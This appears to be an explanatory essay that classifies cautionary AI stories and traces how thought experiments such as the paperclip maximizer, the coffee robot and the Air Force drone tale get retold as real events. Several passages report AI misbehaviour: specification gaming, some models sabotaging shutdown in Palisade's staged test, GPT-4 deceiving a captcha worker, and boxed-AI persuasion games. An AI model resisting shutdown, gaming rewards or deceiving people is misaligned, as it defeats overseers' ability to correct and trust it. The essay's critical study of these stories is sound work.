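# AI thought experiments mistaken for real events

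## Kinds of cautionary AI story and how to tell them apart

Writers and speakers illustrate the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) with short cautionary stories, some true and some made up. In one true story, from 2016, a program that the AI company OpenAI had trained to play a boat-racing game stopped racing and circled a lagoon for points. The AI that turns the whole world into a paperclip factory is a hypothetical example used in an argument. In both stories, a machine follows its instructions literally and so defeats their purpose, which is why authors often tell them together. A listener who hears them together has little to indicate which one happened, and people do confuse such stories. In 2023, news outlets reported that a US Air Force drone had "killed its operator" in a simulation that nobody had run.

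### Objectives, rewards and specification gaming

People who build a learning program have to define what counts as doing well, which is called the objective. In reinforcement learning, a program (the "agent") learns by trial and error, and the objective is expressed as a reward, a number the agent receives for its actions. Training pushes the agent to collect as much reward as possible over time. Anything the designers wanted but left out of the reward has no effect on what the agent learns.

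*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from the AI company DeepMind, defines specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In its first example, a simulated robot arm was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent earned the reward by flipping the red block over, which raised the bottom face without stacking anything. Krakovna and colleagues blame the designers' specification of the task, since the learning algorithm worked as it should. A better algorithm might make the problem worse, because it can find loopholes that a weaker one would miss. By 2020 they had collected around 60 cases of specification gaming.

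The boat race is probably the best known of these. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described it in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The game, CoastRunners, gives points for hitting targets along the course and none directly for progress around it. The OpenAI team assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it turned in a large circle, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but it still scored 20 percent more on average than human players. All this took place inside a video game, despite the words "in the wild" in the title, and Clark and Amodei considered it harmless and amusing in that setting.

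### Six kinds of story

*Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) sorts such stories into "Reported Failures" and "Hypothetical Failures", with the *Terminator* films under the second. Two headings are too few. The reported failures include a road death, in which a car killed a pedestrian; a computer simulation, in which creatures fell over to gain speed; and a demonstration that the American Civil Liberties Union set up to make the point that Amazon's face-recognition software would flag members of Congress as wanted criminals. The hypothetical failures include a hack of a DNA sequencer that somebody did demonstrate, though it used software flaws that did not exist at the time.

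Besides asking whether a story is "real", a reader needs to know who ran the test or system it describes, when they ran it, what record exists and which parts somebody made up. The answers divide these stories into six kinds.

| Kind | Definition | Question that identifies it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented case | A story made up to illustrate a point, whose teller does not claim that it happened | Who ran it? (Nobody, and the teller does not pretend otherwise.) |
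| Forecast scenario | A made-up story set in the future, which its authors offer as one way that events could go | When does it take place? |
| Staged test | An experiment in which a real AI system acts in circumstances that researchers made up | What did the researchers make up, and what did the system do? |
| Documented laboratory failure | A fault that developers did not set out to produce, in a real AI system they were building or testing, with a first-hand record | Who ran it, and where did they write it up? |
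| Incident | An event outside any invented setting, in which an AI system affected real people, property or systems | Whom or what did it affect? |
| Apocryphal anecdote | A story that people tell as true and for which nobody has found a first-hand record | Who was there? |

Invented cases include both thought experiments and fiction. A thought experiment is an invented case used in an argument, in which the writer supposes certain conditions and works out what would follow. The paperclip factory is one, and anyone who wants to dispute it has to dispute the suppositions or the reasoning, since there is no record to check. Fiction, such as a film, need not argue for anything. Invented cases also appear in factual writing. After several examples of programs that really ran, Krakovna and colleagues describe a traffic system that nudges its users towards destinations that are easier to reach,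 which is distinguished from the earlier examples mainly by the word "hypothetical".

A forecast scenario can look just like fiction, but events can prove it right or wrong. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in 2025, depicts "one of many possible futures", but its stated goal is "predictive accuracy". Kokotajlo told the Lawfare podcast that the real future would probably be quite different in many ways. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland gave another reason for writing a scenario, saying that it "feels more pressing or real" to readers than an abstract argument.

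That feeling can persist even when a story is labelled as hypothetical. In February 2026 the investment research firm Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, written as a memo from June 2028. Its preface called it "a scenario, not a prediction". In the memo, unemployment was 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 share index was down 38 percent. On the following Monday the Dow Jones index fell 1.7 percent. City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off* linked the fall to the memo, along with uncertainty over trade and pressure from new AI tools. Bloomberg Government's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the week's dip might be the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". The sellers may have come to think the crisis more likely without believing that it had happened. That is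 sensible if the memo's reasoning was good, and less so if its vividness persuaded them. The trading firm Citadel Securities thought the reasoning was bad, and Fortune (2026) reported that it answered the memo with current economic data.

A staged test puts a real AI system in an invented situation. The research group Palisade set models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic some simple maths exercises. Once a model had worked through three of them, it saw a warning that requesting a fourth would trigger a shutdown of the computer. Clark reported in a newsletter that some OpenAI models avoided the shutdown, and might try to sabotage it even when instructed to allow it. An honest retelling should include both the models' sabotage and the fact that Palisade made up the warning.

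The boat race differs from this because its developers wanted a program that raced well, and what the boat did in the lagoon surprised them. Intention is an awkward basis for a definition, but the first write-up often records it. Clark and Amodei, for example, explain what the team had assumed before they describe what went wrong.

An incident harms somebody or something outside the experiment. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. According to Scott and Yampolskiy, the software treated the pedestrian as a false alarm because reacting to too many false alarms had made the ride jerky. The boat race caused no comparable harm, so it is not an incident in this sense, although the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, lists it and gives its timing as "post-deployment".

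The standard apocryphal anecdote is the tank detector. In the story, the US Army trained a neural network (a program that learns patterns from examples) to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. It worked perfectly at first but failed on new pictures. Someone then noticed that the tank photographs all came from cloudy days and the empty ones from sunny days, so the network had learned to distinguish the weather. The essayist Gwern Branwen searched for the original source for *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and found only retellings that cite other retellings or nothing. They disagree about the decade, whether the tanks were American, Soviet or plywood, and whether the giveaway was cloud, shadow or how the film was developed. The story most likely began with a comment by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. He recalled in 2013 that, about half a century earlier, he had suggested at a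 talk on a tank-detecting network that it merely told bright pictures from dim ones. Gwern found no sign that anyone ever confirmed this. Laveen Kanal, whose project was probably the one Fredkin heard about, remembered the method working well enough for the Army to classify the reports. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus called the story a "legend" in a 1992 article, but Hubert Dreyfus retold it without that word in a book published the same year.

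The fault in the tank story can happen even if there is no record of the story itself. Gwern also quotes Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher who made the same mistake. Dietterich's student workers photographed 54 classes of insect in alcohol, one class at a time. The bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day, and the trained classifier turned out to be using the bubbles to tell the classes apart and ignoring the insects. This story has a named witness who ran the project, so lecturers can use it to make the same point as the tank story. Gwern thinks they should, partly because a legend doesn't show how common or serious the problem is.

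### Three different errors

The most obvious error is to treat an invented case as a real event, as people did with the drone story. Readers then mistake an argument for evidence, and those who would have questioned its assumptions see no reason to look for them.

Readers can also mistake a staged test for unprompted behaviour. In 2017 the writer Evgeniy Nikolaychuk described a neural network that had learned to look for snow in the background instead of learning the difference between dogs and wolves. Gwern traced the story to a 2016 paper by Ribeiro and colleagues, who had "trained this bad classifier intentionally" to test whether people would notice the flaw with the help of a tool that explains a classifier's decisions. After seeing the explanations, almost everyone did. The snow detector existed and behaved as Nikolaychuk described, but the retelling left out that the researchers had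 built the fault in. Retellings of how GPT-4, an OpenAI model, deceived a worker to get past a captcha similarly tend to leave out that this happened in a test researchers had arranged.

A third error is to exaggerate a real event. In one popular story, the founders of AI research claimed, for their 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, that a single graduate student could solve computer vision in a summer. Gwern compares this with the written proposal of 1955, which asked for ten people for two months and expected "a significant advance" on one or more of several problems. The workshop and the founders' optimism were real, but the claim about the graduate student was added later.

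Even careful authors get details wrong in this way. Krakovna and colleagues write that the CoastRunners agent received a "shaping reward", an extra reward that designers add to guide an agent towards a distant goal, for hitting green blocks. In OpenAI's own account, the points came from the game's scoring, which the team used, assuming it tracked the race. The difference is small, but it changes the designers' mistake from writing a poor reward to using an existing score without noticing what it measured.

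The errors should be kept separate because a correction that fits one can be false for another. Someone who believes the drone story needs to be told that nobody ran the simulation, but it would be wrong to tell someone who believes the snow detector story that it never happened.

### Role-plays, war games and simulations

Some cases are harder to classify. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, was arguing with people who thought a superhuman AI would be safe if it were sealed in a computer and could only exchange text with its makers. He said it would persuade them to release it. They could not imagine what it could say to persuade them, so he offered to play the AI himself. Another person would play the "gatekeeper", who had the power to release it, and the two would talk in a private chat for at least two hours. Yudkowsky would pay the gatekeeper if the AI stayed in. Nathan Russell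 played gatekeeper for $10 in March and David McFadzean for $20 in July, and both let the AI out. Other people then offered stakes of thousands of dollars, and Yudkowsky played three more games, winning the first and losing the next two.

After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote down a protocol. The person playing the AI may not offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper may argue, refuse or drop out of character, but has to keep talking until the time is up. If the gatekeeper asks for a cure for cancer and then tests it, the person playing the AI decides how the test comes out. Neither player may reveal what they said unless both consent.

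These games are best described as an invented case that people acted out. No AI took part, so they were neither a staged test nor an incident. They aren't an apocryphal anecdote either, because they took place, and the first two have dates and named players. They are evidence against the claim that a determined person could not be talked round, because a human managed it. They are much weaker evidence for anything beyond that, because the gatekeepers knew there was no AI at the other end, those in the first two games had only $10 or $20 riding on the decision, and nobody can examine the winning arguments, which were kept secret. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Scott and Yampolskiy nonetheless cite the page on the games as analysis that found confining a superintelligence difficult "if not impossible", which is far more than two chat sessions can support.

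A tabletop war game raises the same issue with more players. People take the parts of governments, companies and perhaps an AI, and work out where their moves lead. The players make real choices in response to made-up events. *AI 2027* drew on games of this kind. The game is an invented case, and a story based on it becomes a forecast scenario when its writers present it as a likely future. But if the organisers have a language model play one of the parts, that model's moves belong to a staged test. "In a war game, the AI attacked first" could therefore describe either a person's guess about what an AI would do or a model's actual output.

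Stories about computer simulations are the hardest to classify, because in everyday speech "simulation" can mean either a running program or an imagined scene. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that was learning to walk and instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, exploiting a bug in the simulator. The robot and the ground were simulated, but the program really ran and produced this behavior, so this was a documented laboratory failure. It would have been a staged test if researchers had planted the bug to see what the agent would do.

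Krakovna and colleagues argue that such a case is relevant to the real world, even though the real world has no simulator bugs, because the bug is incidental. The designers had assumed something false about the robot's surroundings, and designers of real systems do that too. For example, the designers of a traffic-routing system might assume that its software has no security holes. The argument seems right as far as it goes, but the traffic system is also an invented example, so it shows how the fault could occur in real systems without showing how often it does.

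A simulation, unlike a thought experiment, has code, a date and somebody who ran it. The Air Force relied on this distinction when it disowned the drone story. In Task & Purpose's *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation*, an Air Force spokesperson calls the story "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation". According to The War Zone, the colonel who had told the story said the service had never tested an armed AI in this way, "real or simulated".

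## The paperclip maximizer, the coffee robot and King Midas: first wordings and retellings

The Air Force had to explain that its drone story was a thought experiment. Three of the most familiar invented cases in writing on AI risk seem to have needed no such correction: an AI that turns the world into paperclips, a robot that stops people from switching it off before it has fetched the coffee, and King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. In the early texts, words such as "could", "if" or "in the fable" show that each case is invented. Later writers changed or omitted those words, credited a famous passage to the wrong text, and gave Midas an ending that Ovid did not write.

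### Paperclips

The paperclip maximizer is usually traced to *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), a short conference paper by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. The paper mentions paperclips in two sentences. The first is in a list of ways in which a superintelligence, a mind far better than the best human minds in practically every field, would differ from other technologies. Bostrom writes that it "seems perfectly possible" to have a superintelligence whose sole goal is something arbitrary, "such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and which would resist any attempt to alter that goal. The second is in a passage on risk, where Bostrom writes that well-meaning programmers might make a big mistake in designing the goal system, which could result in a superintelligence that turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into "paperclip manufacturing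 facilities".

Bostrom tells hardly any story. He does not say who builds the machine or when, and nobody tries to switch it off. He marks the scenario as hypothetical with "seems perfectly possible", "such as", "could" and "example", and warns near the start that the paper can offer only a "cartoonish sketch of a few selected ideas".

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) has a version with more plot. An AI that manages production in a factory is given the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and converts the Earth and then large parts of the observable universe into paperclips. Bostrom tells this in one sentence in the present tense, without an "if" or a "could". The sentence appears among other made-up examples in a discussion of how a superintelligence might go wrong, so readers of the chapter are unlikely to misunderstand it, but anyone who copied out only that sentence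 would leave out the context that marks it as made up.

Eliezer Yudkowsky may have thought of the paperclips first. On 11 March 2003 he wrote to the Extropians mailing list, whose members discussed future technology, about a class of hostile AIs. He expected them to have no admirable qualities beyond "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He added that this goal looks stupid to people only because of their own moral makeup. Bostrom presented the paper at a conference in Baden-Baden that opened on 28 July, and had put it on his website by 5 August. Yudkowsky's message came more than four months before the conference, but authors submit conference papers well in advance, so Bostrom could have written the paperclip passage before March. His paper cites two of Yudkowsky's works, but neither for the paperclips.

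Yudkowsky remembers an even earlier message, and in February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it. An AI-assisted search of the archives of Extropians and SL4, a mailing list he founded, found no mention of paperclips before March 2003. The search cannot have been thorough, because it put the start of the SL4 discussion in June 2004, and Yudkowsky's *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics* (2004) was sent to that list on 15 February. Another subscriber, Keith Henson, had suggested that an AI might start thinking about what paperclips are for, and move on to report covers or magnetic media. Yudkowsky asked what difference that would make to "a mind that only wants paperclips".

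When the podcaster Sam Harris asked Yudkowsky in 2018 where the thought experiment came from, he replied, "As far as I know, it's me," and a moment later, "It could still be Bostrom." The exchange appears in *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), a transcript from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works. The evidence doesn't seem to settle which of them came up with it.

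Yudkowsky was much firmer about what the case means. He told Harris that he had been worried about an AI ending up with "a randomly rolled utility function". A utility function is the measure by which a system ranks outcomes, and this one would happen to rank a tiny molecular shape that looks like a paperclip highest, though nobody had asked for paperclips. In his view the story was distorted "in being whispered on" into one about a paperclip factory whose AI takes over the universe. He objected that the first general AI will come out of a research lab, where people are "not dumb enough to tell their AI to make paperclips".

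AI safety researchers now call it an outer alignment failure when people give a system the wrong goal, and an inner alignment failure when they try to train it towards one goal and it ends up with another. Yudkowsky says he meant the paperclip maximizer as an example of an inner failure, and some of his readers have renamed it the "squiggle maximizer" to make this clear.

The surviving texts only partly support Yudkowsky's account. His message of March 2003 doesn't mention molecular shapes, but does mention manufacturing. Bostrom's "big mistake in designing its goal system" sounds more like an outer failure, and it was in print from the beginning, so careless retelling can't fully explain the version Yudkowsky dislikes. The factory's role did change, though, between Bostrom's paper, where the earth is turned into factories, and the book, where the AI starts in one. Yudkowsky may be right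 about what he had in mind, but no text from 2003 found so far confirms it.

Whichever failure produces the machine, the paperclips also illustrate what Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, the idea that very high intelligence can go with almost any goal. Yudkowsky defended it to Harris with a second invented case, in which a visitor from another dimension offers people a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip they make. People would find effective ways to make paperclips, and they would still grow food and do research. Yudkowsky argued that a system that valued paperclips for their own sake could plan just as well.

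### A quotation credited to the wrong text

The most quoted wording of the paperclip case comes from Bostrom's interview with the journalist Kathleen Miles, *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, not from either of the 2003 texts. It begins "Suppose we have an AI whose only goal", and the AI then realises that it would be better off without humans, because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain atoms that could become paper clips. The copy of the interview on Noema magazine's website is undated, but Miles describes *Superintelligence* as new and mentions that Elon Musk had tweeted his concern about AI "earlier this month". The Register (2015) reproduces a tweet dated 3 August 2014 in which Musk recommended the book and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", so the interview is almost certainly from that month.

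Know Your Meme, an encyclopedia of internet culture, prints the passage in its entry *Paperclip Maximizer* directly under a sentence about the 2003 paper, as though it came from there. In 2022, Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence* had the passage a few lines below the statement that Bostrom described the case in 2003, which could lead readers to make the same mistake. The passage isn't in the paper, which also spells "paperclips" as one word, while the interview has "paper clips".

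In 2003 Bostrom described a machine that would resist changes to its goal. He did not argue in that paper that it would get rid of people because they might switch it off, or that it would use their atoms, but readers of Know Your Meme would wrongly think he had. They would still not think that any of this had happened, because the passage starts with the word "suppose". Anyone who copies it from the beginning also copies this sign that it is hypothetical, even if they get the source wrong.

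Miles treated the case as an argument rather than a news report, and changed one of its suppositions to see whether the conclusion still held. She asked whether programmers could limit the AI to 100 paper clips a day for ten days. Bostrom answered that the AI would then try to maximise the probability of having made exactly the right number. It would still have reason to get people out of the way, and after finishing the clips it might keep counting them, perhaps with an apparatus the size of a planet.

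### Fetching the coffee

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, summarized the off-switch argument as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In his hypothetical, a robot's only task is to fetch coffee, and it will fail if someone switches it off. A sufficiently capable robot therefore has a reason to prevent that, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

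Russell seems to have arrived at the line gradually. Answering the website Edge's annual question to scientists in 2015, he used paper clips as the "well-known example" of a badly chosen goal and introduced it with an "if". Coffee appears there only as something a domestic robot learns about by watching its owner in the morning. In June 2016 Russell wrote in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* that a machine cannot achieve its purpose "if it is dead". His next sentence begins "So if we send out a robot with the sole directive of fetching coffee", and he concludes that the robot would have a strong incentive to disable its off switch or even to exterminate anyone who might interfere. This is the earliest dated print version found so far, though Russell may well have used the example in earlier talks. In slides for a MIRI colloquium from about the same time, he made the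 point as a joke: death isn't bad in itself, "It's just hard to fetch the coffee after you're dead."

By January 2017 the line had its familiar form. Russell (2017) put it in brackets in *Provably Beneficial AI*, slides for a conference of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk. It follows the claim that staying in existence improves the odds of success for any primary goal. Russell (2017) put it in quotation marks, like a proverb, in *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI*, slides for a workshop that month. Both sets of slides use it to lead up to a theorem that a robot uncertain about what people want has an interest in letting them switch it off.

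Later that year Russell gave a TED talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI* (2017), and told the audience to repeat the line to themselves three times a day. He then showed them a PR2, a robot "that we have in our lab", with a big red off switch on its back, and acted out its reasoning. The robot must fetch the coffee and can't do so if it is dead, so it must disable the switch and "probably taser all the other people in Starbucks". This version resembles a news story more than any other does, because the machine, the laboratory and the coffee chain all exist. Russell did signal that the scene was hypothetical. He introduced the reasoning with "If we do it the classical way" and joked that the PR2 had obviously been listening to his talk, and the audience laughed. On slides from 2020, he wrote the same reasoning in the robot's voice, starting with "I must fetch the coffee". Readers may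 gather from the heading, "The off-switch problem", that this is a puzzle, but the lines themselves don't include the word "suppose".

Other people's versions vary too. Yudkowsky quoted the line to Harris as "You can't bring the coffee if you're dead", replacing "fetch" with "bring", but he kept the condition by adding that this assumed the robot had no other instructions. The blog post *You can’t fetch the coffee if you’re dead* summarises the argument from Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) and presents it as a general truth that an intelligent machine "understands that it can’t complete its objective if switched off". This wording makes the conclusion of an argument sound like an established property of machines, though nobody would take it for a report about a particular robot.

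*Book Review* (2020), a review of *Human Compatible* on the blog Slate Star Codex, mentions the book's "cute vignettes about hypothetical robots". The reviewer understood that they were hypothetical, and was more struck by how normal Russell made everything sound. The reviewer thought Russell could report aliens landing on the White House lawn so calmly that people would find it interesting and then turn to the sports page.

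Another of Russell's invented examples looks much more like news than the coffee robot does. In Scientific American, he wrote that "if one poorly designed domestic robot cooks the cat for dinner", the whole industry will be out of business. The January 2017 conference slides presented this as a headline in capital letters, "DERANGED ROBOT COOKS KITTY FOR FAMILY DINNER", with no newspaper, date or comment. Russell told the TED audience to "imagine your domestic robot's at home" before they saw the headline. Someone who saw only a photograph of the slide would have just the word "kitty" to suggest that the story was invented.

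### Midas

Unlike the paperclip maximizer and the coffee robot, Midas is based on a real person, a king who ruled Phrygia, in what is now Turkey, in the late eighth century BC. The golden touch is a legend, and its ending differs between versions.

Aristotle mentions the Midas story in the *Politics* while arguing that money is not the same as wealth. A man with plenty of money, he writes, could still "perish with hunger, like Midas in the fable" (Benjamin Jowett's translation). Ovid tells the story in full in the *Metamorphoses*, where the god Bacchus grants Midas's wish as a reward for returning his old companion Silenus. Nathaniel Hawthorne rewrote it for children in *A Wonder-Book for Girls and Boys* (1851) and gave Midas a daughter. His narrator admits that he made her up, calling her a little girl "whom nobody but myself ever heard of", and names her Marygold because he likes odd names.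 Russell told his version in the TED talk.

| Version | What happens to Midas | Can he undo the wish? | Who else turns to gold? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aristotle | He dies of hunger, as the comparison implies | Aristotle does not say | Nobody |
| Ovid | He can't eat or drink, and begs for mercy | Yes, by washing in the river Pactolus | Nobody |
| Hawthorne | He can't eat his breakfast, and repents | Yes, with river water | His daughter, whom the water restores |
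| Russell | He "died in misery and starvation" | No | "His relatives" |

In Russell's version, Midas's family turns to gold, as in Hawthorne, and Midas dies of hunger, as in Aristotle. It has no rescue, though both Ovid and Hawthorne include one. Russell may simply have remembered the story that way, but the change suits his concern about machines that people cannot stop, since Ovid's Midas has something like an off switch. Russell knew that such stories can end well, because he had pointed out in Scientific American that people in genie stories often use their last wish to cancel the earlier ones.

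The mathematician Norbert Wiener had already used such stories to talk about computers. In a 1960 article in *Science*, he recalled the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom goes on fetching water until it nearly drowns him, and W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for money and receive it as compensation for their son's death. The magic in these tales carries out wishes literally, and Wiener thought machines could do the same. He also made up an example that is quite close to the paperclip factory, though it came 43 years earlier and has much smaller consequences. If the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity, it may produce enough unsaleable bottles to bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped it.

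Wiener concluded that people who use a machine they cannot easily interfere with "had better be quite sure" that they have given it the purpose they really want. Russell quoted this sentence in the magazine article, on the conference slides and in the TED talk. In the talk, he added that it could have come from King Midas, and he called stating an objective that differs from what one wants "the King Midas problem".

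The same joke on the conference slides makes Midas look like a historical source. Russell quotes Alan Turing (1951) and then Wiener (1960), and below Wiener's name he puts "King Midas, c540 BCE". The historical king lived well over a century before that date, and the golden touch is a myth with no date at all. Russell also told the TED audience about Midas in the past tense without saying that the story was a myth, presumably because he thought they knew.

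### Whether anyone has reported them as events

No known published report presents the paperclip maximizer as a real event, and there is no clear example for the coffee robot either. Writers on AI use Midas as a comparison. The errors on record are milder than mistaking a thought experiment for a real event. The lack of examples is weak evidence that such reports don't exist. A proper search would have to cover other languages, talks and social media, as well as retellings without the famous words, such as a story about a laboratory where "a robot disabled its switch".

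Several writers introduce the paperclip maximizer as a hypothetical and then narrate it as a story. *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, a 2014 press article on the website of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, asks readers to "Imagine a machine" with the goal of getting as many paper clips as possible. The next sentence is "First it collects them", and the story continues in the present tense. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (Scientific American, 2017), Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, calls the case a "thought experiment" and then describes how an AI uses up its raw materials, moves on to any atoms within reach, including humans, and soon fills the universe with paperclips and paperclip makers.

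Shermer retold the scenario in the present tense, as English speakers normally do when they tell jokes or summarise films, and he did not mistake it for a real event. He disputed its suppositions, objecting that such scenarios depend on a long chain of "if-then contingencies". He quoted a list of them by Alan Winfield, a professor of electrical engineering: people have to build an AI equal to a human, the AI has to understand fully how it works, improve itself into a superintelligence and start consuming resources, and people have to fail to pull the plug.

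The word "experiment" has caused a more serious slip in the same 2003 paper that contains the paperclips. Bostrom suggests there that a superintelligence on an isolated computer might persuade its handlers to release it, and says there is "even some preliminary experimental evidence that this would be the case". He cites Yudkowsky's AI box games, in which a person played the AI. A reader who did not check the citation could reasonably conclude that someone had tested a machine, so this passage comes closer to turning an invented case into a real event than any of the paperclip retellings do.

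In October 2017, according to Know Your Meme, the designer Frank Lantz released a game in which the player controls an AI whose goal is to turn all matter in the universe into paperclips. Someone who says that an AI did this "in a simulation" could therefore be describing this game, which many people have seen, although a human player makes the AI's decisions.

### Why listeners rarely believe them

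The paperclip story ends with everyone dead, so nobody could mistake its ending for news. The earlier parts also strike people as absurd. Yudkowsky told Harris that some people respect intelligence too much to believe that a brilliant machine would care about paperclips, while others think of machines as lifeless things that do what they are told, and can't believe that one would become so powerful. Harris had interviewed a guest of each kind. The physicist David Deutsch expected AIs to inherit human values, and the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson said he would unplug the machine or shoot it. Both were arguing about whether such a thing could happen, so neither was likely to believe that it already had.

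People recognise the Midas story as fiction because they learned it as a myth and because it contains a god and a magic wish. A lack of detail cannot be the reason, since Midas has a name and a kingdom, and Russell supplies a date.

The coffee robot is probably the easiest of the three to believe. A machine could plausibly interfere with its own shutdown, and some of OpenAI's models did so in Palisade's staged test. But most versions of the story don't include a specific robot, owner or date, so a journalist would have nobody to contact to check it. The PR2 in the TED talk shows how easily a speaker can add such details without meaning to deceive anyone.

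Nobody seems to have tested these explanations, and they rest on very few cases. If they are right, a shortened version of the paperclip story would be much easier to mistake for a real event. "Researchers told an AI to make paperclips, and it resisted when they tried to switch it off" leaves out the ruined universe and sounds like an ordinary laboratory result. The drone story included a believable machine, a colonel and an air force from the start.

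## The Air Force drone that "killed its operator"

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told the drone story at the Future Combat Air and Space Capabilities Summit. The Royal Aeronautical Society held the summit at its London headquarters on 23 and 24 May 2023. It had just under 70 speakers, and more than 200 delegates attended from the armed services, industry, universities and the media.

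Hamilton's background made the story believable, because he would probably have known if the Air Force had tested an AI drone that turned on its operator. He was an experimental test pilot and commanded the 96th Operations Group at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, a centre for testing drones and aircraft that fly themselves. He had also helped develop a system that takes over an F-16 fighter when it is about to hit the ground.

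In the story, an AI-controlled drone has to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator makes the final decision on each strike. The drone gets points for destroying sites and misses out on them when the operator says no, so it kills the operator. The trainers then teach it that it will lose points for killing the operator, so it instead destroys the communication tower the operator uses to give it orders. A real test with this result would be a good example of specification gaming, because the trainers give points for destroying missile sites and apparently none for obeying the operator.

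### The society's summary

Most of what the public knows about the talk comes from *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (Robinson and Bridgewater, 2023), a long article on the society's website. Tim Robinson and Stephen Bridgewater, who edit the society's magazine, AEROSPACE, called the article a "snapshot" of the two days and gave Hamilton a few paragraphs. *How a false story about the Air Force’s ‘rogue’ AI* (2023), from the military news site Sandboxx, dates the article to 26 May.

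Robinson and Bridgewater introduced the story by writing that "one simulated test saw an AI-enabled drone tasked with" destroying SAM sites. They then quoted Hamilton as saying "We were training it in simulation to identify and target a SAM threat" and, a few sentences later, "It killed the operator". He began the part about the tower with "We trained the system". Hamilton described the training in the past tense, and "we" suggests that his own colleagues did it. Neither the quotations nor the surrounding sentences include "suppose", "imagine" or "hypothetical".

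The heading was "AI – is Skynet here already?", a reference to the military AI that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films. A picture caption raised the question of whether an AI-enabled combat drone could turn on its creators. The word "could" is the nearest thing to a hint that the case was invented, but readers might just as easily think the test had answered the question. Robinson and Bridgewater also described the example as "seemingly plucked from a science fiction thriller", which implies that it didn't come from one.

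The same article covered both real simulations and openly invented stories. One speaker described a project in which an AI plays a commercial war game thousands or even millions of times to find the best mix of forces. Another, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Brown, was writing short stories about future operations to help decision-makers think about new technology. Robinson and Bridgewater introduced Brown's talk immediately after Hamilton's with the phrase "on a similar note", but clearly described Brown's stories as fiction. Readers who compared the two had good reason to think Hamilton's account was not fiction.

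### From a simulated test to a death

According to Sandboxx, the article attracted little attention until 31 May, when people began posting screenshots of it on social media. News outlets around the world picked up the story the next day.

Tom's Hardware's *US Military Drone AI Simulation Reportedly Turned on Its Human Operator* (2023) reproduces a widely shared tweet of 1 June that began "The Air Force trained an AI drone to destroy SAM sites" and went on "The AI then started attacking the human operators." The tweet replaced Hamilton's "we" with the Air Force and his one operator with several. It also left out the word "simulation", though the word appeared in the attached screenshot.

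Some outlets got the story from social media rather than from the society's article. In *It looks like the machines are already taking over* (2023), the US radio station 98.7 The River credited Armand Domalewski, a Twitter user who had taken the story from the society. The station called it "this incident" and drew a lesson about ethics from it.

Most news organisations kept some version of the word "simulation", at least at first. Vice's first headline was *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test* (2023). According to a fact-check by the British broadcaster Channel 4, Insider's headline said that the drone had tried to attack the operator in "a US military simulation". The Guardian (2023) began with "a virtual test staged by the US military" and added, "No real person was harmed." That was true, but the reassurance suggested that the test had taken place.

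The Irish Times' *AI-controlled US military drone reportedly kills operator in test* (2023) used the Guardian's copy under a headline that did not include the word "virtual" or "simulated". The technology site TweakTown went further with the headline *AI-powered drone kills US military official during training exercise*. People do die in training exercises, so someone who saw only this headline would reasonably conclude that a person had died. The line underneath put "killing" in quotation marks and mentioned a simulation. TweakTown also changed the story by saying that the drone sometimes destroyed a missile site after the operator had told it not to. In Hamilton's version, the drone killed the operator because it could not ignore a "no".

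Some retellings also made Hamilton an eyewitness. Robinson and Bridgewater had written that "one simulated test saw an AI-enabled drone", where "saw" means little more than "involved". Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023) reported that Hamilton "said he saw a simulated test". The newsletter Forever Wars, in *The Three Laws of Robotics Will Be Violated Like All Other Laws* (2023), even put "simulated test he saw" in quotation marks, though the society's article does not contain those words. Both pieces reported the denial that the test had happened, but still made the evidence for it sound stronger than it was.

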